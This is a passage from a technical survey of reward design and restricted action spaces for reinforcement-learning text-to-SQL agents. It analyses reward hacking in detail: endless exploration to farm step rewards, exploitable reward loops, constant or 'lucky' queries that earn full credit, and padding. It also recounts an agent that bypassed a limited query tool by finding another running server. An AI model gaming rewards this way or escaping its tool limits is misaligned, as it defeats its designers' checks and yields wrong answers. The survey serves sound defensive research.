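| Random actions | 0% | 0.247 | 15 |
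| Trained model (Qwen3-0.6B) | about 30% | about 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Perfect play | 100% | 1.168 | 3.5 |

The random policy never answers, so its entire reward of 0.247 comes from exploring. The trained model earns about 0.30 from correct answers and only about 0.05 from exploring. Its total reward is therefore only about 0.10 higher than the random policy's, even though its accuracy is 30 percentage points higher. An agent that explored as briefly as the trained model would have to answer about 20% of questions correctly to earn as much as the random policy.

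Exploring can earn at most about 0.3, so an agent that never answers always scores below one that answers correctly. The write-up defends the design on this basis, but when a weak model answers instead of exploring, its answer is usually wrong and earns 0. Answering also ends the episode, so the agent gives up whatever it could have earned by exploring further.

In another version of the rewards, the developers capped the total progress reward instead of rewarding the change in closeness. The agent then explored endlessly and never answered. This is a clear case of reward hacking, although the write-up gives no figures for it.

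The reward may not have been the only cause. At one point, the developers warmed the model up on 347 single-turn examples, half of which described a table, and the model learned to describe tables indefinitely. They then tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from this behaviour, but every attempt came out the same, so every advantage was 0. Warming the model up on 120 complete episodes, each ending in an answer, solved the problem. It is unclear from the write-up which warm-up the model had in the experiment with the cap.

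With complete episodes and the final rewards, the agent usually finished in about four steps without wandering. It also learned to recover from errors, for example by looking up a column in another table after a query failed. With longer training, it sometimes ended with "Task complete" instead of answering. The developers think this may be learned caution. A wrong answer and a missing answer both earn 0, so the final reward gave the agent no reason to prefer guessing.

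These results come from one very small model and 50 questions per evaluation, 91% of which needed only one or two tables. A second version of the trained model scored 24% in one evaluation and 32% in another. The developers didn't train a model without step rewards, so they can't say how much the rewards helped.

### Potential-based shaping

The progress reward in SQLEnv is based on *potential-based shaping*, which its write-up credits to Ng and colleagues (1999). Let $\Phi(s)$ be a score for how good a situation $s$ is, such as the closeness of the agent's latest result to the reference result. Each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ earns the change, $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, this adds up to

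$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),
$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the start and the end matter. If the agent goes in a loop and returns to the same situation, the loop earns nothing.

When GRPO trains on only the total reward of each attempt, shaping reduces to partial credit for the last result, $\Phi(s_T)$. All attempts at a question start from the same situation, so they have the same $\Phi(s_0)$, which drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Shaping removes the reward for loops, but an agent can still collect the reward for a near miss and never answer.

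A designer can close this gap by setting $\Phi$ to 0 at the end of every episode, whether or not the agent answers. Shaping then adds the same total, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every attempt, which gives GRPO no extra signal. So if GRPO uses only totals, shaping can't both help with groups where every attempt fails and leave the ranking of attempts unchanged.

The cancellation also breaks if the designer limits the size of each payment. SQLEnv does this to keep training stable, and its limits are unequal. Suppose an agent alternates between two queries whose closeness scores differ by 0.15:

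| Step | Change in score | Reward after limits |
|---|---|---|
| From the worse query to the better one | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Back to the worse query | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Whole loop | 0 | +0.05 |

Seven such loops take 14 steps and earn 0.35, which is about the trained agent's average.

SQLEnv's other rewards may well prevent this. The 0.02 reward for running a query without error cancels the 0.02 penalty for taking a step, but repeating an earlier query carries a further penalty of 0.03. With two repeats, the loop earns $0.05 - 0.06 = -0.01$. To gain reward overall, the agent would have to reword its queries so that they didn't count as repeats, and the developers don't explain in their write-up how the environment recognises a repeat. SQLEnv also groups the closeness scores into bins, which changes the reward amounts. The developers acknowledge that binning and limits depart from the theory,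 and they don't report an agent that exploited them.

Equal limits on rewards and penalties wouldn't solve the problem. If both were capped at 0.10 per step, an agent could improve its score by 0.20 in two steps, earning 0.20, and then lose the whole improvement in one step for a penalty of only 0.10. A designer who wants small rewards can scale down $\Phi$ instead, so that gains and losses still cancel.

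SQL-ASTRA penalises setbacks more heavily than it rewards improvements, which is the safer imbalance. Its trajectory reward, given once at the end, multiplies each improvement by 1 and each setback by 1.5. If the score rises by $d$ and falls back again, the loop earns $d - 1.5d = -0.5d$. With equal weights, loops earned nothing, and the trained model repeated itself in unnecessary loops, presumably because the reward did almost nothing to discourage it. It scored 60.1% on BIRD, compared with 64.2% for the version with unequal weights. The paper also claims a mathematical guarantee that the agent converges to the correct query, but its proof shows only that loops lose reward. This is a much weaker result, since an agent can avoid loops and still end with a wrong query.

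Rewarding improvement has a weakness of its own, because an agent can improve by starting badly. *SQL-ASTRA* lists the total reward for various sequences of right and wrong queries, including these:

| Sequence of queries | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 |
| Wrong, right | 0.90 |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0.80 |
| Right, right | 0.70 |
| Wrong, wrong | −0.10 |
| Right, wrong | −0.60 |

An agent earns less for writing a correct query and checking it with another correct one than for getting its first two queries wrong. After training with this reward, using column scores instead of just right and wrong, the model almost never stopped after one turn. It may have been refining its queries honestly, and its accuracy rose. The paper doesn't report whether its first queries got worse.

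### Outcome rewards and constraints

The simplest response to these problems is to drop most of the side rewards. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a wrong query that runs, and 0 otherwise. The paper describes the reward as based solely on execution correctness, but the 0.1 is a side reward that even `SELECT 3` can earn. If every attempt at a question is wrong and only some run, GRPO magnifies the 0.1 difference like any other. But once all the model's queries run, every wrong query earns the same 0.1, and extra steps don't increase it.

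Yao and colleagues also tried more detailed rewards. They report, without giving figures, that these made models "lazy", meaning that the models collected easy short-term rewards instead of getting the whole query right.

Their 32-billion-parameter model topped the BIRD leaderboard for single models with 71.8% on the test questions. According to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a Databricks model of the same size, also trained with simple rewards, later reached 73.6%. High accuracy evidently does not require complicated rewards.

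These scores don't show that simple rewards are better, because so much else affects accuracy. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, development accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.5% as they switched to online training, a stronger starting model and a better prompt, without changing the reward. That is a larger gain than any from partial credit above.

In comparisons on smaller models, rewards that give partial credit tend to produce slightly higher scores. Papicchio and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.3% on BIRD when trained with the reward from Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and 59.6% when trained with their own. *SQL-ASTRA* reports 69.1% for its best model and 67.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, both trained from the same starting model. But Yao and colleagues report 68.9% for that 7-billion-parameter version, which would leave a gap of only 0.2 points.

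Another response is to keep the side goals but stop rewarding them once the model meets them. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *ConstrainedSQL*, use the match as the only reward $r$ and turn the side goals into constraints:

$$
\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i] \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for each } i .
$$

Each $c_i$ is 1 if an attempt meets side goal $i$ and 0 otherwise. The goals are a reply in the right format, a query that runs, a reply that exceeds a minimum length, a final answer that takes up between 25% and 75% of the reply, and SQL that takes up enough of the answer.

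During training, each constraint has a weight $\lambda_i$, and an attempt earns $r + \sum_i \lambda_i (c_i - 0.95)$. After each update, the weights change according to

$$
\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_i - \eta\,(\bar c_i - 0.95)\big),
$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the share of attempts that met the goal and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. If only 80% of queries run, the weight on running goes up. Once more than 95% run, it goes down, eventually to 0, and the agent earns nothing more for running queries. With fixed weights, the agent would be rewarded for this throughout training.

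The method doesn't remove the incentive entirely. While a weight is above 0, the agent still trains on a weighted sum, and GRPO can magnify the side goals in groups where every attempt fails. An agent can also meet the minimum length by padding its reply.

The researchers compared their models with SQL-R1, an earlier system with hand-designed rewards, using both its published scores and their own attempt to reproduce them:

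| Test | SQL-R1, reproduced | SQL-R1, published | ConstrainedSQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD development set, 3 billion parameters | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| BIRD development set, 7 billion parameters | 60.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Spider test set, 3 billion parameters | 79.7% | 78.9% | 81.3% |
| Spider test set, 7 billion parameters | 83.2% | 86.1% | 86.7% |

ConstrainedSQL beats the reproduced scores in every comparison, but it scores below the published one on BIRD with the larger model. Chen, Pham and colleagues present the method as a remedy for reward hacking, but they measured only accuracy, not how often either system's models exploited their rewards.

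## How typed action spaces are built

Rewards affect which actions an agent learns to repeat, but a designer can also restrict which actions are possible. A *typed action space* is a fixed set of permitted actions whose arguments have declared types. A program checks the arguments before an action runs. For example, an action that describes a table might accept only the name of an existing table.

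Designs range from agents that can write any query to agents that pick each part of a query from a list:

| Design | What the agent produces | What checks it | What runs | On a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A query | The database's permissions and limits | The query as written | An error or a shortened result |
| Checked text | A query | A program that reads the query first | The query, sometimes after edits | A refusal or a rewritten query |
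| Typed tools | A tool's name and arguments | A program that checks the name and the types | The tool's own code | An error, and usually a wasted step |
| Masked decoding | A query, token by token | A grammar or state machine, before each token | The finished query | Cannot happen, because forbidden tokens have probability 0 |
| Slot filling | A series of choices | The program that draws up each list | A query that the program assembles | Cannot happen if the agent can choose only from the list |

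Sandboxes and checks on query text aren't typed action spaces by themselves, but most typed designs have them inside.

### Free text in a sandbox

When an agent in SQLEnv runs a query, the environment opens the database in read-only mode and accepts a single statement that begins with `SELECT`. It stops the query after five seconds and returns at most 20 rows, with a note if there were more. An agent that tries `DELETE FROM orders` gets an error message, and the table stays as it was.

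Even rules this loose exclude some legitimate queries. Analysts often begin a complicated query with `WITH`, which names an intermediate result for later use. SQLEnv rejects even harmless queries of this kind because the first word isn't `SELECT`, so the agent has to rewrite them with nested queries.

Limits on time and rows matter because agents run many queries. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, recorded OpenAI's o3 model on 22 tasks that each required data from two separate databases. The model averaged 12.7 SQL queries per attempt. It used about seven to explore tables and columns, four to try out part of the answer, and only 1.3 to attempt the full answer. Hints about where to find the relevant data cut the total to 10.4. In a separate experiment on BIRD, success rates rose by 14% to 70% as two smaller models made more requests, so a tight limit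 on the number of queries would probably reduce accuracy.

### Checking a query before it runs

The mildest check is whether the database could run the query. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes an option in BigQuery's query tool for agents that returns the number of bytes a valid query would process, or an error if the query is invalid. Portia AI's *portia.open_source_tools.sql_tool* offers a separate tool that validates SQL without executing it. Checks like these catch a misspelled column or a query that would process too much data, but the order-counting query passes because it is valid and processes little data.

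A designer can add rules about what a query must contain. In OpenEnv's *FinQA Environment*, an agent answers questions about companies' annual reports, with at most 50 tool calls per question. It can list a company's tables and look up a table's columns. Snorkel AI, which built the environment, says the agent can also see some sample values. The SQL tool queries one table at a time, requires a filter such as `WHERE` or `HAVING`, and rejects `SELECT *`, presumably to stop the agent from filling its context with entire tables.

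On the little shop's database, this rule would refuse a sensible query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;
```

The query returns a single number but has no filter. An agent could get round the rule by adding `WHERE order_id > 0`, which changes nothing. The rule is also easy to forget. For example, the sample call in OpenEnv's documentation uses `SELECT *`.

Strict rules can cause frequent refusals. HeimdaLLM, a library that validates SQL written by language models, can repair some queries instead of refusing them. According to its documentation, models often select columns that nobody asked for, so many queries fail when the rules forbid those columns. The validator can remove the forbidden columns, add a row limit, or lower an existing one.

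Repair can also make a correct query return a wrong answer. Suppose the owner asks which customers bought groceries, and a validator adds `LIMIT 2` to a correct query. The result then lists Ana and Ben but omits Chloe. Unless the tool reports the change, the agent has no way to tell that the answer is wrong.

Checks can go deeper when the database comes with an *ontology*, a formal description of the kinds of things in a knowledge graph and the links permitted between them. The shop's ontology might state that "placed" runs from a customer to an order and that only orders have a category. Now suppose an agent writes

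```sparql
SELECT (COUNT(DISTINCT ?c) AS ?n)
WHERE { ?c :placed ?o . ?c :category :grocery . }
```

This query matches only customers who are themselves in the grocery category. None exist, so it returns 0 without an error message. An ontology check can reject the query before it runs and give the reason. The check is especially useful for graphs, because an SQL database already reports an error when a query uses a column that doesn't exist.

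Davletiyarov, Khan and Bartolini (2026) built such a check in *Symbolic Separation* for an agent that analyses sensor readings and job records from a supercomputer. A program breaks each SPARQL query into its three-part statements and checks that every class and property exists. It then infers each variable's type, and rejects the query if a property connects the wrong types or if parts of the pattern are disconnected. After a rejection, the model writes a new query, up to a retry limit.

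A query that passes goes to a second language model, which looks for problems such as missing output columns. If its confidence is below 0.9, a model may repair the query, but it can change only the `SELECT` and `GROUP BY` parts. This repair could in principle restore a missing `DISTINCT`, but it depends on a model's judgment rather than a fixed rule.

The researchers compared this system with an agent that read the raw data directly, on 14 tasks that required both retrieving data and analysing it. These are the numbers of tasks that each agent completed:

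| Model | Ontology-checked access | Direct access |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 6 |

The paper's headline result, 86% against 43%, compares the best score in each column, and those scores come from two different models. With GPT-OSS-120B, the agent did better without the ontology. Davletiyarov and colleagues observe that this model often invented measurement names and gave up early, so part of the ontology's benefit seems to depend on how well a model follows the system's instructions.

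On 75 questions that only required retrieving data, the ontology-checked system answered 66 correctly and the direct-access system answered 36. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the check, because the ontology-checked system also matches vague terms to exact measurement names, asks the user for clarification, and links the data into a graph before the model writes a query.

### Typed tools

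*SQLEnv* enforces the format of its four actions with Pydantic, a Python library that checks whether data have the declared fields and types. `DESCRIBE` and `SAMPLE` take the name of a table, `QUERY` takes SQL, and `ANSWER` takes the final answer. Here is how some actions would turn out on the shop's database:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| `DESCRIBE orders` | Column names, their types and the number of rows |
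| `DESCRIBE order` | An error that lists the available tables |
| `DROP orders` | An error that lists the four valid actions |
| `QUERY SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery'` | 3 |

Each of these uses up a step, including the mistakes.

Checking the argument works well for `DESCRIBE`, because the database has a short list of valid table names. But the argument to `QUERY` is declared only as text, so the check accepts every query, and an agent with these four tools can run exactly the same queries as an agent in a plain sandbox. The separate tools mainly make the agent's behaviour easier to follow and to reward. The same is true of Portia AI's separate tools for listing tables, reading their schemas and running SQL.

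A format also creates new ways to fail. SQLEnv's developer describes two in notes on nine training runs (hjerpe, in *Blog Material*). In one run, the tokenizer added empty parameters to the model's tool calls, and training collapsed. In another, the developer had left out the penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model, and the model started to write the tool-response marker instead of the tool-call marker. The environment can't check a call's arguments if it doesn't recognise the call.

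Tools also restrict an agent only if it has no other route to the data. In one trial by Davletiyarov and colleagues, an agent had to use an older query tool but couldn't get any data from it. It searched the file system, found a running server for a different query tool, and sent its queries there. Neither tool's checks could have prevented this, because the weakness was in the isolation between the programs.

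### Masked decoding

A language model normally chooses each token from its entire vocabulary, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3. As Yang and colleagues point out, this leaves the reward to teach the model what a valid output looks like. *Constrained decoding* removes the invalid options instead. Let $A(s)$ be the set of tokens that may follow the text so far, $s$, and let $\pi(v \mid s)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $v$. The new probabilities are

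$$
\pi_A(v \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi(v \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} \pi(u \mid s)} & \text{if } v \in A(s),\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

Suppose the shop's database has two tables, `orders` and `payments`. After the word `FROM`, a model assigns a probability of 60% to `purchases`, 30% to `orders` and 10% to `payments` (treating each name as one token). The database has no `purchases` table, so the mask removes that name, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 75% and 25%.

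The mask probably helps in this case, but it can also hide a problem. If the owner asks about refunds and the database doesn't record any, an agent that writes free text will query a `refunds` table, get an error and perhaps report that the data are missing. Under a mask, the agent can only name tables that exist, so it may write a valid query about payments instead.

A mask that contains only SQL's grammar ensures that keywords and brackets are in the right places, but it permits tables that don't exist. *LearnedSQLGen* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2022) also builds the schema into the mask. It generates test queries for databases, such as queries that return between 1,000 and 2,000 rows. A small neural network writes each query one item at a time. Each item is a keyword, a table or column name, an operator, a value from the data or an end marker. The full set contains between 1,962 and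 4,280 items, depending on the database.

A *finite-state machine* tracks how far the query has got and which items may come next. It makes the network write the `FROM` part first, because the permitted columns depend on the table. It also enforces type rules, so averages must use numeric columns and joined columns must have matching types. The full machine would be very large, so the system builds only the part it needs as the query grows.

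Each finished query is valid by construction, but it doesn't necessarily do what the user wants. Zhang and colleagues asked for queries returning 1,000 to 2,000 rows on a standard test database and compared three methods:

| Method | Queries that hit the target |
|---|---|
| Random queries from a grammar | 0.06% |
| Adjusting values in hand-made templates | 17.2% |
| LearnedSQLGen | 54.1% |

The random queries also followed a grammar but almost never hit the target, so LearnedSQLGen's advantage must come mostly from training on the database's estimate of the result size. A row count is a much simpler target than the answer to a question, so the 54.1% result is weak evidence of how well such a system would answer questions.

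### Filling slots from a changing list

LearnedSQLGen picks whole names and values instead of word fragments. *Slot filling* goes a little further by turning the query into a series of decisions that a person would recognise. A program shows the agent a list of options, the agent chooses from it, and the program uses the choice to make the next list.

Here is the query for "How many distinct customers bought groceries?", built this way:

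| Step | Decision | Permitted list | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Table | `orders`, `payments` | `orders` |
| 2 | Operation | list values, count rows, count distinct values | count distinct values |
| 3 | Column to count | `order_id`, `customer`, `category` | `customer` |
| 4 | Next part | add a filter, finish | add a filter |
| 5 | Column to filter | `order_id`, `customer`, `category` | `category` |
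| 6 | Comparison | equal to, not equal to | equal to |
| 7 | Value | clothing, grocery, toys | grocery |
| 8 | Next part | add another filter, finish | finish |

The program then assembles and runs the query:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE category = 'grocery';
```

Several lists depend on earlier choices. Step 2 offers no sums or averages because `orders` has no column of amounts, and step 6 leaves out "greater than" because categories are text. Step 7 contains only the categories in the table, so the agent can't guess `'Groceries'` and get a count of 0. The agent could still choose "count rows" at step 2 and end up with the order-counting query, which is also well formed.

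The list of values is the hardest to provide. The shop has three categories, but it may have thousands of customers. LearnedSQLGen takes a random sample of 100 values from each numeric column, which is enough for generating test queries. An agent that answers questions couldn't look up order 30412 if the sample didn't include it. The designer could let the agent type the value instead and check only that it is a number, but this brings back free text in that one slot.

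Long lists also raise the question of how a language model should choose from them. Usually the model writes its choice out as text. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dyad*, add a component that scores the permitted actions directly. A second network, the action encoder, turns the description of each action $a$ into a list of numbers $z_a$. The language model reasons in text as usual, and when it produces a special token, its internal state $q_t$ determines the probability of each action on the current list $A_t$:

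$$
P(a) = \frac{\exp(z_a \cdot q_t)}{\sum_{b \in A_t} \exp(z_b \cdot q_t)} .
$$

Actions not on the list have zero probability. The encoder processes each action separately, so the system can store the encodings and reuse them until the descriptions change. When a new action appears, the system encodes only that one.

Zhan and colleagues first trained part of the encoder on synthetic examples of good choices, and then trained the system by reinforcement learning. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 85.0% to 90.9% on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and from 73.4% to 75.2% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also trained models in one environment and tested them in others. Their system beat the version that writes actions as text in 41 of 48 comparisons, though often by only a point or two. They tested it on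 household tasks, shopping, customer service and software repair, but not on database queries. A database's tables and columns would suit the method because they make natural lists, but numbers and dates would need some other treatment.

### What restriction costs

Every restricted design leaves out some questions, and designers can easily leave out important ones by accident. LearnedSQLGen doesn't support `LIKE`, which matches part of a text, so it couldn't find customers whose names begin with "An". Its published list of keywords doesn't include `DISTINCT` either. Without `DISTINCT`, the order-counting query is still short, but the correct one needs a nested query that groups the orders by customer and then counts the groups. An agent that learns by trial and error would presumably find the short query first and, on the original five rows, earn full reward for it.

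Restrictions that work on the designer's own examples may also fail on other people's questions. Davletiyarov and colleagues in Bologna had a more rigid system before their ontology-checked one. It recognised a fixed set of terms and required dates in a single format. It scored 93.6% on 1,000 questions generated from ten templates, but 56% on the 75 retrieval questions, which researchers had rephrased in their own words. For example, it ignored phrases like "last 10 hours" because they didn't match its date format.

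Even unrestricted SQL can't express every query that could be useful to an agent. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find out how a tariff on electronic goods will affect a company. It would help to search for any table or row related to electronics, whatever the wording, but SQL has no operation for that.

The second drawback is upkeep. The Bologna group's earlier ontology had no classes for power or cooling equipment, so agents couldn't reach three of the nine data sources. The group had to redesign it, and the new version has 36 classes and 78 properties. A program that reads its lists from the live schema needs less maintenance. When the shop adds a `status` column to mark cancelled orders, such a program offers the column immediately. With a hand-written list, somebody has to remember to add the column, and until then the agent can't exclude cancelled orders.

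Restriction can also lengthen an episode. The slot-filling example took eight choices to build a query that a model could write in one step. If each choice were a separate step, the query would use eight of SQLEnv's 15 steps, not counting exploration, and leave too few for a second attempt. But a restricted system doesn't always use more computation. In the supercomputer experiments, the best ontology-checked agent used a median of 300,000 tokens per successful task and the best agent with direct access used 713,000, though the two ran on different models. The agent with direct access used many of its tokens on retries that failed.

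A designer who doesn't want to pay these costs can leave the agent's actions unrestricted and use their structure only in training. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, do this for agents that type commands into a computer's command line. Their method parses every command into a tree of its parts, flattens the tree into a sequence $\sigma(a)$, and measures how far apart two commands are by

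$$
d(a_i, a_j) = \frac{\mathrm{Lev}(\sigma(a_i), \sigma(a_j))}{\max(|\sigma(a_i)|, |\sigma(a_j)|)} ,
$$

where $\mathrm{Lev}$ is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Two searches for different words in different files come out as close together, because the measure depends on a command's form more than on its file names and values.

During training, the method groups attempts that ran similar commands at the same point in a task. An attempt that ends better than the others in its group gets extra credit for that step. Steps in the same attempt can therefore have different advantages, unlike in plain GRPO. The method combines this step-level comparison with comparisons of whole attempts and of branches that followed similar histories.

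On database tasks from the AgentBench benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model got 15.1% of answers exactly right before training and 23.6% after training with this method. Four other reinforcement learning methods lowered its score to between 9.5% and 13.8%. Su and Wen thus got some benefit from the structure of actions without forbidding any, although the improvement reflects the whole method, not just the grouping of commands.

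## Which exploits a restricted action space removes and which it leaves

Restricting an agent's actions means it can't answer some questions, and the restrictions need maintenance, so they have to remove enough exploits to be worthwhile. How much they can achieve is partly a mathematical question, because there is a theorem about when a proxy reward is safe to optimise.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

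A *policy* is a complete description of how an agent behaves, giving the probability of each action in each situation. Write $\tilde J(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward of an agent with policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

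$$
\tilde J(\pi) < \tilde J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi') .
$$

Rewards are hackable if the policy set contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, where switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*, and optimising the proxy can't do harm.

Take the question of how many distinct customers bought groceries, and suppose that an agent can submit only three queries:

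| Final query | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Count distinct grocery customers | 1 | 1 |
| Count grocery orders | 1 | 0 |
| Count all orders | 0 | 0 |

Three policies each submit one fixed query every time. If one reward is higher for one of these policies than for another, the other reward is either higher for it too or equal for both. Execution match is therefore unhackable over these three policies, even though it rewards a wrong query.

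The rewards become hackable if agents can choose at random. An agent that submits the correct query half the time and counts all orders the other half averages 0.5 on both rewards. An agent that always counts grocery orders averages 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, so switching from the first agent to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Hackable pairs are therefore the norm. This result is relevant to language models because they normally choose with some randomness.

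In the simplest version of the proof, an agent can flip a weighted coin at the start of an episode to choose which policy to follow. Suppose the rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best by both rewards and one that is worst by both, and let the agent follow the best with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Its average on each reward rises linearly with $\lambda$, from the lowest any policy gets to the highest. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore has the same proxy reward as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ and the same true reward as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$, for some $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than $\pi$ on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards are unhackable. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards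 rank all policies alike. In the grocery example, the order-counting agent has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, and the halfway mixture is the half-and-half agent.

It also does not help to consider only nearly deterministic agents, or only agents that score close to the maximum on the proxy. An agent that submits the correct query 95% of the time and otherwise counts all orders meets both conditions. It averages 0.95 on each reward, and the proxy still ranks it below the agent that always counts grocery orders.

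If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, however, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation. A typed action space does not by itself make the set of policies finite, because even with two actions there are infinitely many ways to divide the probability between them. The earlier theorem therefore still applies when the agent is limited to a hundred queries instead of all of SQL.

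Removing actions helps if they are the ones on which the two rewards disagree. If the designer disallows the order-counting query in the table above, the two rewards agree on every remaining action and every mixture of those actions. For a single choice with rewards of 0 and 1, this is the only way to prevent reward hacking, unless one of the rewards is constant.

The exception shows how little "unhackable" guarantees. Suppose a designer builds a grammar that can't count distinct values, which removes the correct query instead of the exploit. Every remaining query has a true reward of 0, so no change of policy can lower the true reward. The rewards are then unhackable by definition, but training still teaches the agent to count orders.

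The theorem also doesn't imply that hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues call their definition strict, arguably too strict, and training may never find the harmful policies. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the researchers had expected. They suspect that, in the Qwen 3 models they used, hacking learned on one problem doesn't readily transfer to others.

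### Exploits against designs

Even the least restrictive sandbox, a read-only connection, stops an agent from deleting every order in the shop. If the grader used the same copy of the database, that deletion would make the agent's query and the reference query both return 0. The table shows how three read-only designs affect other exploits. Typed tools that accept a query as text count as "Free SQL".

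| Exploit | On the shop's database | Free SQL | Grammar with typed-in values | Slots filled from lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | Read a table of old reports | Remains | Removed if the grammar omits the table | Removed if the list omits the table |
| Constant answer | `SELECT 3` | Remains | Removed if the output must be a column or a count | Removed on the same condition |
| Padding | `WHERE 1 = 1` | Remains | Partly removed | Mostly removed |
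| Remembered rows | `WHERE order_id IN (1, 2, 4)` | Remains | Remains | Remains, but takes more steps |
| Lucky query | Count orders instead of customers | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Collecting step rewards | Inspect tables and never answer | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Doing nothing | Return nothing when nothing is the right answer | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Constant answers are where a restricted grammar does most good. In the audit by Rai and colleagues, every constant answer earned full reward, and an agent that fills slots has no slot for a bare number in the output. It can, however, build a roundabout version from permitted parts:

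```sql
SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE order_id = 3;
```

This query returns a single row containing 3, as the reference query does. For a table whose rows are numbered from 1, the list of permitted values includes the answer to most "how many" questions. Forbidding queries from listing the column they filter on would not fully prevent this. Order 3 is the only clothing order, so a query for the order numbers in the clothing category also returns 3.

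The restriction also has to cover how an agent answers. *SQLEnv* accepts a value as the answer, so an agent can count the rows it has seen and submit the count without writing a query that computes it. That is fine when the user needs the number only once, but if the user wants a query to run again next month, the grader should accept only the query that the program assembled.

Requiring every condition to consist of a column, a comparison and a value from a list prevents most padding, such as `1 = 1`, which has no column. If the agent can type in its own values instead, it can still add `order_id > 0`. Even when it must choose from lists, it can add `category = 'grocery'` twice, unless the designer removes each condition from the list once it has been used.

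Remembered rows are more stubborn. The slot-filling design in the previous section joins its filters with `AND` and offers only "equal to" and "not equal to" for text. Suppose it treats order numbers the same way. The agent then can't ask for orders 1, 2 and 4, but it can exclude the others:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders
WHERE order_id <> 3 AND order_id <> 5;
```

Each exclusion takes four choices, so a step limit would make this impractical on a table with thousands of rows. Removing order numbers from the list of filters would rule out honest questions about particular orders, and it wouldn't be enough, because `WHERE customer <> 'Dev'` also leaves three customers.

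### Why lucky queries survive

Every lucky query is well typed, and there can be a surprising number of them. Suppose an agent may only count things in the `orders` table, with at most one filter. It can count rows or the distinct values in any of the three columns, which makes four operations. The columns contain 12 different values between them (five order numbers, four customers and three categories). Each value can be "equal to" or "not equal to", which makes 24 filters, plus the option of no filter. That gives

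$$
4 \times 25 = 100
$$

possible queries. On the original five rows, 19 of them return 3, and one of those 19 is correct. The others include the number of categories in the shop and the number of customers other than Ana.

An agent that picked one of the hundred queries at random would earn full reward 19% of the time but be correct only 1% of the time. In a group of six such attempts, the probability that at least one earns the reward is $1 - 0.81^6 \approx 72\%$, while the probability that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.99^6 \approx 6\%$. Random strings of SQL would hardly ever run, so the restricted agent gets far more signal from GRPO early in training, but most of that signal is wrong. These numbers exaggerate the problem for a real system, because a model doesn't choose at random and coincidences are common on a five-row table, where every count is between 0 and 5. Still, restricting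 an agent to queries that run doesn't prevent it from being rewarded for a wrong query that happens to return the right answer.

A fixed grammar can remove exploits that are wrong whatever the question is, but it has to keep lucky queries that are wrong only for the question at hand. It can exclude `SELECT 3`, which is a bad query for practically any question about the shop. It has to allow a query that counts grocery orders, because that query is right when the owner asks about orders, even though it is wrong when the owner asks about customers. Removing the lucky queries would take a list of allowed queries that depends on the question, and drawing up a perfect list would require already knowing the right query.

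### Collecting rewards with a few moves

Typed actions don't prevent an agent from collecting step rewards, and some designs give it more chances to do so. In *QueryGym* (Ananthakrishnan, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores with actions such as previewing a table, then builds its query from operations such as filtering rows, selecting columns and joining tables, and sees the intermediate results. A developer who rewarded every valid operation in an environment like this would also reward filters that don't help produce the right query.

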